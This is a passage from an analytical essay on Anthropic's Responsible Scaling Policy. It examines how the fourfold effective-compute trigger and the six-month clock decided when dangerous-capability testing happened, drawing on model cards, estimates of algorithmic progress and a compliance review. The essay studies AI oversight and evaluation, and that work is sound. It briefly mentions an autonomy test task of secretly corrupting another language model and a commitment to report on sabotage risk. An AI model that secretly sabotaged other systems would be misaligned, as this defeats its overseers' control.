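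The choice among these slopes could determine whether a model reaches a fourfold trigger. On the same scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap corresponds to 3.5 times the compute on the Llama 2 slope, 4.0 times on the original Llama slope and 8.0 times on the Llama 3.1 slope. None of these is Anthropic's own slope, and the scores include gains from post-training, so the figures do not show what the company would have found. A regulator without access to Anthropic's baseline runs would have had little besides estimates like these to rely on.

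Work published in 2026 has not narrowed the range. Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two. A factor of 15 over six years is about 1.57 a year. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show some of the gains, and that harder tests in coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers.

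*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* is at the other extreme. A commenter replied that its result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expected that leaving them out would bring the estimate close to earlier ones. Later models look efficient when compared with a very inefficient one, and the same would happen to a developer whose baseline model was inefficient.

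Ho's own best guess, in his review for Epoch AI, is a tenfold gain each year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The last column below shows how long a developer would take to reach a fourfold rise at each rate if it never enlarged its training runs.

| Estimate | How the researchers judged performance | Gain per year | Months to a fourfold rise |
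|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57x | 37 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss, projected from small models | 2.1x | 22 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | 2.7x | 17 |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6x | 9 |
| Epoch AI | Judgment from many studies | 10x | 7 |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Compute needed to catch up with leading models | 60x | 4 |

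These estimates do not all measure the same thing, so averaging them would not help. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, of three well-known figures that all imply a halving time of six to eight months, two concern the cost of training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

### One developer and its own models

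A company that compares its own successive models avoids much of this uncertainty. It knows exactly how many operations each model took, while outside researchers often have to guess, and they compare laboratories with different data, tokenizers and skills over a decade of progress. The company can also keep its old code, its old training data and a private test text. It needs to measure only about a fourfold increase, whereas the 2024 study tried to measure a 22,000-fold one. Over the smaller increase, as the worked example showed, errors in E and α largely cancel if the slope is right. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

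It also doesn't matter much to the developer that some methods work better at larger scale. Davidson guesses that companies already compare each new model with the previous method's curve. In his example, the 2026 methods look about 3.3 times as efficient at the size of the new model, but only 2.5 times as efficient when the company tries them at the size of the old one. That difference matters for forecasting what research could achieve without more computers. The trigger, however, applies to the new model at its full size. That model matches what the old methods would have done with 10^26 FLOP, so K is 10 however the company divides the increase between better methods and larger scale.

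A regulator comparing two companies has none of these advantages. The companies' loss figures are not comparable, as the first section explained, and a common test does not solve the problem. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives an example from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021, reached the same scores as two families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute, although it allocated its compute by an older and less efficient rule. An official who assumed that newer models use better methods would have ranked the families in the wrong order, with an error large enough to hide a fourfold interval.

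The developer's own comparison is still less reliable when the training data changes. Patel and Han could not use loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different datasets, and a company that changes its data between models has the same problem. K comes out too high if the test text resembles the new training data more than the old, and too low in the reverse case. Epoch AI attributes most of the recent efficiency gains to better data, so this problem will arise with most new models.

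The other weakness is that the company chooses the fit. If reasonable fits give estimates on either side of four, a company that has already seen the results can pick one that avoids a test. It could give up most of that freedom by fixing the test text, the weights and the fitting procedure before training starts, which Anthropic's published policy did not do. It could also calculate a range for K and run the tests once the top of the range reaches four. With α anywhere between 0.04 and 0.06, it would test when the central estimate reaches about 3.0.

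## The 2024 redefinition and the separate clock for post-training

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced its first policy with version 2.0, which kept the fourfold trigger but limited it to gains from pretraining. For improvements made after pretraining, Anthropic counted months instead and required full danger tests once six months of improvements had accumulated. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, which Anthropic dates to 31 March and 14 May 2025, did not change the trigger. It stayed in force until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

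### A quick check before the full tests

Version 2.0 put a cheaper step in front of the full tests. In this preliminary assessment, Anthropic asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the full tests, which it now called a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if it met at least one of two conditions:

- It performed notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which the company defined as a rise of fourfold or more in effective compute.
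- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment when neither condition required one. Otherwise the model needed no further testing.

The comprehensive assessment had four parts. First, Anthropic had to map the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and argue that it had not missed an important one. Second, it had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that low scores did not come from badly designed tests. Third, it had to show that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fourth, it had to make an informal forecast of how much the results would rise with further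 training and elicitation before the next round of testing. The company aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

The burden of proof also changed. In 2023, a model set off the alarm by passing enough tasks. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic expected that it might spend a long time unable either to show that its models were close to a threshold or to rule out the risk.

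### What K measures

Anthropic defined the fourfold rise in a footnote, using the ratio K from the previous section. A pretrained model reached a given K if it did as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would with K times the training compute. The word "pretrained" excluded fine-tuning, which removed the mismatch between the definition and the example in the 2023 policy. The company's own summary of the changes does not make this exclusion obvious, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* adds the words "excluding post-training" in brackets when quoting it. If a developer gave an existing model new tools or more reinforcement learning, K stayed at 1, however much the model improved.

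Anthropic planned to track K during pretraining, on datasets such as coding and science. Jared Kaplan, who became the Responsible Scaling Officer when version 2.0 came out, later said reinforcement learning is the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. By his account, Anthropic would have been measuring coding and science before the model had learned much of what makes it good at them.

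Version 2.0 fixed the fourfold threshold more firmly than the quantity it applied to. In the footnote, Anthropic also said it would explore different ways of measuring effective compute and might replace the concept with another metric "in a similar spirit". Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the officer's or the chief executive's judgment would prevail.

Anthropic used K for two other decisions. One concerned a model that needed ASL-3 security measures the company could not yet provide. Until those measures were in place, Anthropic would not train another model with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. It would compare each new model with the existing one during pretraining and pause when the new model matched it.

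This is the easiest form of the measurement because K, in the formula from the previous section, equals 1 whenever the two models have the same loss, whatever the values of E and α. The developer needs only the two models' losses on one test text, not a scaling curve. The comparison still doesn't measure post-training, so a new model that stopped at 0.8x could overtake the restricted one after more reinforcement learning.

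The other decision concerned a model that came out just below a capability threshold. The officer could then limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready, but did not have to. With an α of 0.05, for example, a twofold limit would let the reducible loss fall by about 3.4% before training had to stop.

Elsewhere in version 2.0, effective compute had a wider meaning. One capability threshold covered AI that could dramatically speed up AI development, and Anthropic expressed it as two years' worth of growth in effective compute within one year. To put a number on this, the company estimated average growth from 2018 to early 2024:

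4.2 (raw compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35 times a year

It squared the result to get roughly 1,000. This threshold therefore counted post-training towards effective compute, but the trigger did not. Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, but it gives a rough idea of how large the company thought the post-training gains were, which the trigger accounted for by elapsed time.

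### Small steps and two clocks

Under version 2.0, each new model was compared with the last fully tested model, so a developer could not avoid the tests by moving in small steps. Suppose a company fully tests a model and then releases three more, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. None of the three comes near a fourfold rise over its predecessor. But their effective compute is 1.6, 2.6 and 4.1 times that of the tested model, so the third needs a comprehensive assessment.

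The fourfold condition affects the date of a test only if a model meets it before the time limit runs out. At a steady pace, effective compute must grow more than 256-fold a year (4⁴) to rise fourfold within three months, and more than 16-fold a year (4²) to do so within six months.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Months to a fourfold rise | With a three-month clock | With a six-month clock |
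|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12 | Clock first | Clock first |
| 12x | 6.7 | Clock first | Clock first |
| 16x | 6 | Clock first | Both together |
| 64x | 4 | Clock first | Compute first |
| 256x | 3 | Both together | Compute first |

Without post-training, Anthropic's historical estimate comes to 4.2 × 2.8, or about twelvefold a year. At that pace, the six-month clock would run out about three weeks before effective compute had risen fourfold. A moderately faster year, or one large training run, could now trigger the compute test first. Under the old three-month clock, that would have taken an extraordinary jump.

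Because the conditions were separate, a model could improve substantially while falling just short of both. At Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, six months of post-training gains are equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute. A model with a K of 3.9 and nearly six months of such gains would have improved almost sevenfold in total without needing a full test. If the company had multiplied the two kinds of gain and tested whenever the product reached four, growth of 35-fold a year would have required a test about every 4.7 months.

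### Why Anthropic counted months

Anthropic explained in the six-month condition itself that it used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric to estimate the impact of post-training improvements more precisely. In a footnote, it described finding such a metric as an ongoing area of research, and it repeated the same words in May 2025.

One candidate already existed, in a paper to which the policy itself linked. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. It takes three steps:

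1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add an enhancement, such as a web browser or a better prompt, and measure performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that the plain model would have needed to reach the higher score.

The gain is C′ ÷ C. This is the same construction as K, with an enhancement in place of a better training method.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They looked in published results for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a large model without it, which puts a lower limit on the gain. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 worked with a verifier, a second copy of the model trained to pick the best of 100 answers. On mathematical word problems it beat a 175-billion-parameter version that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Some of their other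 estimates were:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
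| Software that runs the model as an agent (LATS) | Over 10 in coding | None | About 80x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science; over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many benchmarks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

In its domain, the verifier alone was equivalent to more than two fourfold increases in effective compute. It used only 0.05% of the original training compute, but Anthropic's K would have stayed at 1.

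The same table shows why a company could not simply add these figures to its trigger. InstructGPT's gain ranged from nothing to several thousand times the compute, depending on the task, and the highest figure came from human ratings, which its developers had trained it to improve. Gains also look very large on tests where extra compute barely helps. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a curve to the mathematics results instead of taking a lower limit, they estimated that cleaned text combined with majority voting (submitting the most common of many answers) was equivalent to 1.2 million times the compute, but they distrusted estimates of that size. For many agent tasks C′ does not exist, because no plain model can do them. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that combining enhancements yields much less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to tell.

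A trigger would need the total gain from all these methods over a given period. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate a yearly rate but produced only very rough figures. Its main conclusion was that the available data was insufficient and that researchers would have to run experiments, ideally on tasks related to dangerous abilities.

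Anthropic's claim that it had no metric was therefore fair in 2024, and a calendar deadline had advantages. Anyone who knows the date of the last assessment can work out when the next is due, and no choice of test text or curve can change it. Elapsed time is also a reasonable rough guide to progress in post-training, because developers cannot scale up post-training quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that doing so takes a great deal of testing, experimentation and specially collected data. But a fixed number of months is a good proxy only while the pace of progress stays about the same.

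### Reinforcement learning and inference since 2024

The pace then increased. In September 2024, a month before version 2.0 took effect, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this kind of reasoning. Six months therefore brings about 7 points where it might have brought 3. Not all of the difference comes from post-training, because the newest reasoning models also start from better pretrained models.

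Other evidence separates the effects of pretraining and post-training more clearly. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's figures, lists three successive Claude Sonnet models with almost the same pretraining loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have outperformed GPT-4.5 with less total training compute by putting more of it into post-training. A developer that did this could release its most capable model yet with a K below 1. Under Anthropic's policy, only the time-based trigger or the officer's discretion would then have led to a full test.

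Models can also improve when the people running them spend more on each answer. Several of the gains in the table above required spending 10 to 200 times the usual amount. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. As this capacity grows, more users can afford the expensive methods and get more from a model whose weights have not changed. Measurements made during pretraining cannot capture such gains. The six-month clock covered them in principle, but only if testers spent as much on each task as a determined user would.

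There has since been some progress towards a metric for both stages. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess as a small-scale substitute for language. They pretrained models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, where a computer can check every move. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters, they derived a joint formula:

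score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(R ÷ R₀)

Here L is the pretraining loss, and f is a fitted curve that converts it into a score. R is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is a fixed reference amount. Every tenfold increase in R adds g to the score, and g is larger for models pretrained on more text. At a given level of R, pretraining loss predicted the ranking of the models' final scores almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value.

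A developer with such a formula could express both stages in one unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 6 points to a model's score, and the baseline method would have needed four times the pretraining compute for the same gain. The extra reinforcement learning then counts as a K of 4, and a single fourfold trigger can cover it.

This formula is not yet a working rule. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, but that model is also small, and mathematics is another field where answers are easy to check. The formula holds only while scores are well below their ceiling, and it leaves out tools, prompting and agent software. Reinforcement learning is also more than a minor correction under the formula, since the share of compute assigned to it for the best result rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter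 model to 28% for one with 680 million. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

### A longer interval for better tests

Anthropic doubled the interval because, it said, quarterly testing had detracted from thorough tests and better methods. According to its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had also completed one set of evaluations three days late. In the same revision, it dropped the sixfold safety buffer because, it said, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. It also replaced the 1% limit on elicitation costs with a general duty to match the effort it expected from a realistic attacker.

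*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the new schedule weaker than the original. It mainly objected to the promise to test models "routinely" and wanted a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already contained that commitment. Another reader thought the revision was meant to set when testing starts. The 2023 wording implied that each round had to finish within three months of the last, which is awkward for a company that does not know how long its tests will take.

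The critic had a point about the wording, because Anthropic never said how often it would carry out the preliminary assessment, so the six months could in theory pass before anyone checked. He accepted that the company surely intended no more than six months, and wanted a clearer text mainly so that outsiders could compare companies' commitments. He thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but would want tests of the final model before release once models came closer to being dangerous. He conceded that these tests would delay releases and tempt companies to rush.

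A critic from SaferAI objected more broadly that the policy had become vaguer, when he had expected it to become more specific as the technology advanced. The first policy had defined one threshold by a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, while the second described abilities in words and left the company to argue that a model lacked them. Others answered that the old numbers had been less firm than they looked, since Anthropic had called its tasks examples and placeholders. For the trigger itself, the charge of vagueness is only partly right. Version 2.0 stated the baseline and the meaning of K more exactly than the 2023 policy had, but it was less definite about the assessment that followed and the result that would count as an alarm.

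Anthropic's growth estimate allows a rough check on whether the longer interval between tests was worthwhile. At 35-fold a year, including post-training, models improve about 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six, so the three extra months allow a further 2.4-fold improvement before the next test. The longer interval was worthwhile if the more careful tests cut testers' underestimation of a model by at least that factor.

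That is plausible for 2024. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team who had worked on the revision wrote that the models had been significantly under-elicited, but were far enough from the thresholds for the risk to be low. Some of the tests had lacked step-by-step reasoning, which Davidson and colleagues estimated was worth more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks, though they got much lower figures from a different set of models. The trade-off gets worse as progress speeds up. At 100-fold growth a year, three extra months allow a further 3.2-fold increase. There is also less room for error once models are close to a threshold.

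Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had passed its comprehensive assessment, and they shared that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release. The policy also promised a yearly outside review, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. When the critic called for strong outside auditing of the assessments themselves, an Anthropic employee answered that he knew of no third party able to do it. A member of METR agreed that the group could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading developer, but said the bigger obstacle was whether developers were willing to share access and information.

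## How the trigger worked in practice

Anthropic used the fourfold trigger from September 2023 to February 2026. For three releases in that period, it announced that the new models had not set off the trigger. It gave no figure for their effective compute, and it tested them for dangerous abilities anyway. The table compares those releases with three that had fuller rounds of tests.

| Release | What Anthropic reported about the trigger | Tests before release |
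|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | No mention of effective compute in its account of the risk tests | First full round, covering autonomy, biology and cyberattacks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Below the fourfold threshold; no figure | The same three areas, plus outside testers |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | Full protocol not triggered; no figure | The same three areas, plus outside testers for the Sonnet model |
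| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Neither condition named in its account of the release decision | Full round, on six versions of the model |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Served as the baseline for Opus 4.1 | Full round, including outside testers |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Neither condition met; no figure | Automated tests only |

### The first full round

Claude 3 Opus went through what Anthropic called the first full test of its evaluation process, so there was no earlier fully tested model to compare its effective compute with. Two months later, Anthropic reported in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was testing models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, as the policy required.

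Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* shows how rough the tests were at this stage. The company ran them in several rounds, some on versions from earlier in training, and used a version of the model that refused fewer requests. On autonomy, Opus failed at least three of the five sample tasks, which kept it under the 50% mark. Anthropic had simplified some of the policy's tasks, reasoning that a model that failed an easier version would also fail the full one. When the task was to secretly corrupt another language model, for example, it supplied a machine with the necessary chips already attached. It also stopped before ten tries when the model was making no progress.

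For biology, Anthropic would have treated it as a warning if Opus raised non-experts' accuracy by more than 25% over using Google alone, or if it improved on Claude 2.1 by 25% on one of two sets of questions. Opus did better than Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice test but stayed below the warning threshold. It did worse than Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design, and Anthropic suspected that its testers had not brought out Opus's full abilities. A multiplier based on those design tests alone would have put Opus's effective compute below Claude 2.1's. Loss is much less erratic than such test results, which helps explain why Anthropic wanted to use it for the trigger.

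The policy used numerical thresholds to determine when to test, but people interpreted the results. In the cyber tests, Opus scored 30% on one task that involved finding a software vulnerability. Anthropic's expert advisers read the transcripts and were not concerned, because the model had needed substantial hints.

### Large gains below the trigger

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case of a model that improved a great deal without reaching the trigger. In Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the company reported that the model "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" for the full protocol, which it had last run on Claude 3 Opus. Four months later, in Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reported that these models had not triggered the full protocol either. Their scores were as follows:

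| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own software engineering test | 38% | 64% | 78% | 74% |
| Real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% | 40.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.1% | 71.1% | 78.3% | 69.2% |

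The largest gain came on the test in the first row. A model has to fix a bug or add a feature in an existing open-source project, usually by editing three or four files. It passes if its code satisfies tests it cannot see. Anthropic used similar tasks in the same round to judge dangerous autonomy, so the model had improved most in a skill that the company treated as relevant to risk.

These scores do not prove that Anthropic misapplied the trigger. One way to judge them is to compare the new gain with the gap between two models of the same generation. On the software test, Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model, scored 21% and Claude 3 Opus, the largest, scored 38%. On the science test they scored 40.4% and 50.4%. Suppose, for illustration, that Opus took four times the compute of Claude 3 Sonnet with the same methods. On the S-shaped curve from the section on measurement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's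 gain over Opus would then be worth about 5.9 times the compute in software, which is over the trigger, and about 3.5 times in science, which is under it. Anthropic could therefore have reached its finding honestly, but a company that measured mainly coding might have reached the opposite one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a clearer example of the same problem. It solved almost twice as many software tasks as Claude 3 Opus but answered fewer science questions correctly, so no single multiplier describes the difference well.

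In June 2024 Anthropic's 2023 policy was still in force, and its definition of effective compute did not match the way it suggested measuring it. Anthropic attributed the gains in risk-related areas to incremental training and elicitation techniques. If those included better fine-tuning, the definition could have given a higher multiplier than the suggested measurement. Anthropic did not report whether it had applied the definition or the suggested measurement.

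Scores can also rise without further training. When Anthropic tested how well the upgraded Sonnet could operate a computer from screenshots, the model completed 14.9% of tasks within the standard limit of 15 steps, and 22% with a better prompt and a limit of 50 steps.

### Which clock was running

Anthropic said it chose to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though its policy did not formally require it. The fourfold condition did not require the tests, but the policy also called for testing every three months. Anthropic had published its results for Claude 3 Opus in early March. If the last round of testing ended around then, the next was due by about early June, shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. Anthropic may have met that requirement with a separate round on Opus, or its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been less voluntary than it suggested.

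It is similarly unclear how Anthropic applied its policy to the October release. Version 2.0, with its six-month trigger, had taken effect a week earlier, and more than seven months had passed since Anthropic published its tests of Claude 3 Opus. The company must either have counted the six months from a later round of tests or have applied the older rules to a model it had tested before the change. Either would be reasonable, but it did not say which it had done. It also called its tests of the upgraded Sonnet "comprehensive safety evaluations", although it said the models had not triggered the full round of tests, which has a very similar name in the policy.

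A calendar condition is simple only if everyone knows which event starts the period. Anthropic published each model's release month, but these documents do not give the date each round of tests ended. The starting point was unclear again in 2025, when Anthropic assessed Opus 4 for a release in May, ran tests of biology and AI research for its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* in September, and released Opus 4.5 in November. The six months restarted in September if that round was a comprehensive assessment, and otherwise ran out in November.

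### Where the early warning came from

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet more thoroughly than any earlier model. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic examined six versions, from an early one with minimal fine-tuning to the final release, and based its decision on the highest score any of them reached. It tested them during training to see how dangerous abilities developed and to adapt its tests to the model's new "extended thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The model learned to do this through reinforcement learning, and under the 2024 definition such an improvement left the multiplier unchanged.

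The results were close to several of Anthropic's thresholds. In one trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic employees scored 27% on average without the model and 57% with a version that had its safeguards removed. Outside participants scored 24% without the model and 50% with it. The model roughly doubled the score in both groups, and Anthropic had judged that a factor of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that a factor of five would add significant risk. On a long virology task, the model scored 69.7%. Anthropic would rule out the ASL-3 level if the score were below 50% and conclude that the model had reached it if the score were above 80%.

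Anthropic concluded that its existing safeguards were still sufficient. It also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, which it had already begun to prepare. Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. This is what a safety policy is supposed to achieve, but the warning came from the test results, and effective compute could at most have determined when Anthropic ran the tests.

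### The one release where the trigger saved work

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 states that the model met neither condition relative to Opus 4, and quotes the policy's rule that no further testing is necessary in that case. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* points out that the dangerous-capability tests and the published card were therefore optional.

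Anthropic ran a reduced set of tests. It left out trials with human participants, probing by outside experts, new tests by government partners, one of its two suites of AI research tasks and a survey of its own staff's use of the model. The automated tests it did run showed small changes in both directions:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
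| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Novel biological engineering questions (score from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Longer virology exercise, second version (score from 0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Best speed-up of a piece of AI code, hard version | 72.7x | 58.5x |

These figures fit the company's finding much better than those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. On the biology questions, the 0.01 difference is far smaller than the 0.09 margin of error. The calendar condition is also easy to check here, because the two releases were less than three months apart.

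One piece of evidence points the other way. In its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.1*, Anthropic quoted a customer, the coding platform Windsurf, whose benchmark for junior developers showed about as large a gain as the step from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, a full model generation. But a company chooses which customers to quote at a launch, and one coding benchmark is weaker evidence than a range of tests on which the model's scores barely changed.

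Opus 4.1 is the only one of the three releases below the trigger for which Anthropic clearly used that result to test less. In 2024, Anthropic tested both new Sonnet models in all the risk areas and let outsiders test them too. Its biology tests of the upgraded Sonnet included measuring how much the model helped non-experts.

### The compliance review

When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it published a review of how well it had followed the old one. Anthropic listed four shortfalls and judged that all had posed minimal risk.

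Anthropic had finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation, and the company thought this made the tests better. At its estimate of 35-fold growth a year, effective compute would grow by about 3% in three days, so the delay hardly mattered for safety. But it shows that the policy had created a duty precise enough for the company to notice a three-day breach.

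Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which could have mattered far more. Anthropic named best-of-N sampling, in which testers keep the best of several answers, and chain-of-thought prompting, the step-by-step reasoning discussed in the previous section. On the ninefold estimate cited there, omitting the second alone could outweigh a full fourfold interval. Checking dates or the increase in effective compute could not have revealed these gaps. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It had recorded the gaps in its internal report and began to track them systematically.

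Anthropic had also replaced the sample autonomy tasks in its 2023 policy with tests it considered a stronger measure of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading of the policy, it should have amended the text first, which would have required the board's approval. Anthropic called this an ambiguity and removed it from the new version. The new tests were probably better, but the company had changed a test that was supposed to bind it without the formal step meant to control such changes.

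### Why Anthropic could not establish the buffer

The fourth shortfall was that, in one domain it did not name, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic said that its current techniques could not confidently predict a buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

The right score for the alarm depends on how quickly the test score rises with effective compute. Suppose that a score of 80% would mean real danger, and that the alarm must leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute. If each fourfold increase adds 10 points, a sixfold increase adds about 13, and the alarm belongs at about 67%. If each fourfold increase adds 25 points, a sixfold increase adds about 32, and the alarm belongs at about 48%. A developer that assumes the slower rate when the faster one is true will set its alarm about 19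 points too high.

In Anthropic's own results, scores on different tests rose at very different rates. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic said were less than a fourfold step apart in effective compute, the software score rose by 26 points and the science score by 9. The tests for dangerous abilities were even coarser. A set of five autonomy tasks has only six possible results, too few to place a model's effective compute within a factor of six. The 2024 biology marks were percentage gains over Google or Claude 2.1, and Anthropic did not link them to any amount of compute.

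Anthropic argued that the risk was minimal for the time being because abilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. But five months earlier, it had written that each new generation of models has "emergent capabilities", which made their properties unusually hard to anticipate. The two statements are compatible if average performance rises smoothly while particular skills appear suddenly. However, a buffer has to work for particular skills, such as designing a virus or breaking into a network, so a smooth rise in average performance is weak evidence that the buffer is adequate.

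This failure undercut the reasoning behind the fourfold interval, because without a measured buffer nobody could calculate the worst-case margin between the alarm and real danger. Anthropic dropped the factor of six from its policy and kept the factor of four without stating how it related to the distance from danger. Testing at fourfold steps could still be sensible, but the company could no longer show that it was frequent enough.

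### What outsiders could check

Anthropic declared three releases below the trigger and published only that conclusion for each. The three addenda omit the measure the company used, the models' results on it and the baseline curve, so readers cannot check the conclusions. They cannot tell, for example, whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.5 or 3.9 times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus.

The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with its American counterpart, while METR made a first exploration of the model's autonomy. All three organisations tested the upgraded version in October. These outside tests examined what the models could do, which is a better guide to danger than an effective-compute multiplier, but Anthropic did not report that any of the organisations had checked how it calculated that multiplier.

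There was more scrutiny inside the company. Anthropic had a separate team to challenge its tests. That team's comments on possible under-elicitation of Claude 3 Opus went to the board, and a summary went to the US Department of Commerce. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. But the public learned of the late round and the missing techniques only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. The disclosure is to the company's credit and makes the review more believable than a report of no shortfalls would have been. A less candid developer could have left out all four shortfalls without outsiders knowing.

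The extra testing also limits what we can learn from the record about the trigger. Anthropic tested all four models in the three releases it had declared below the threshold, so finding that a model fell short saved it little, at least in 2024, and it had little reason to understate the measurement. Nobody has yet seen whether the calculation stays reliable when a company is racing to release a model and a result of 3.9 rather than 4.1 would spare it a month of expensive tests.

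When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it made a new commitment triggered by a model's capabilities rather than a multiple of compute. It promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

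## The triggers of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

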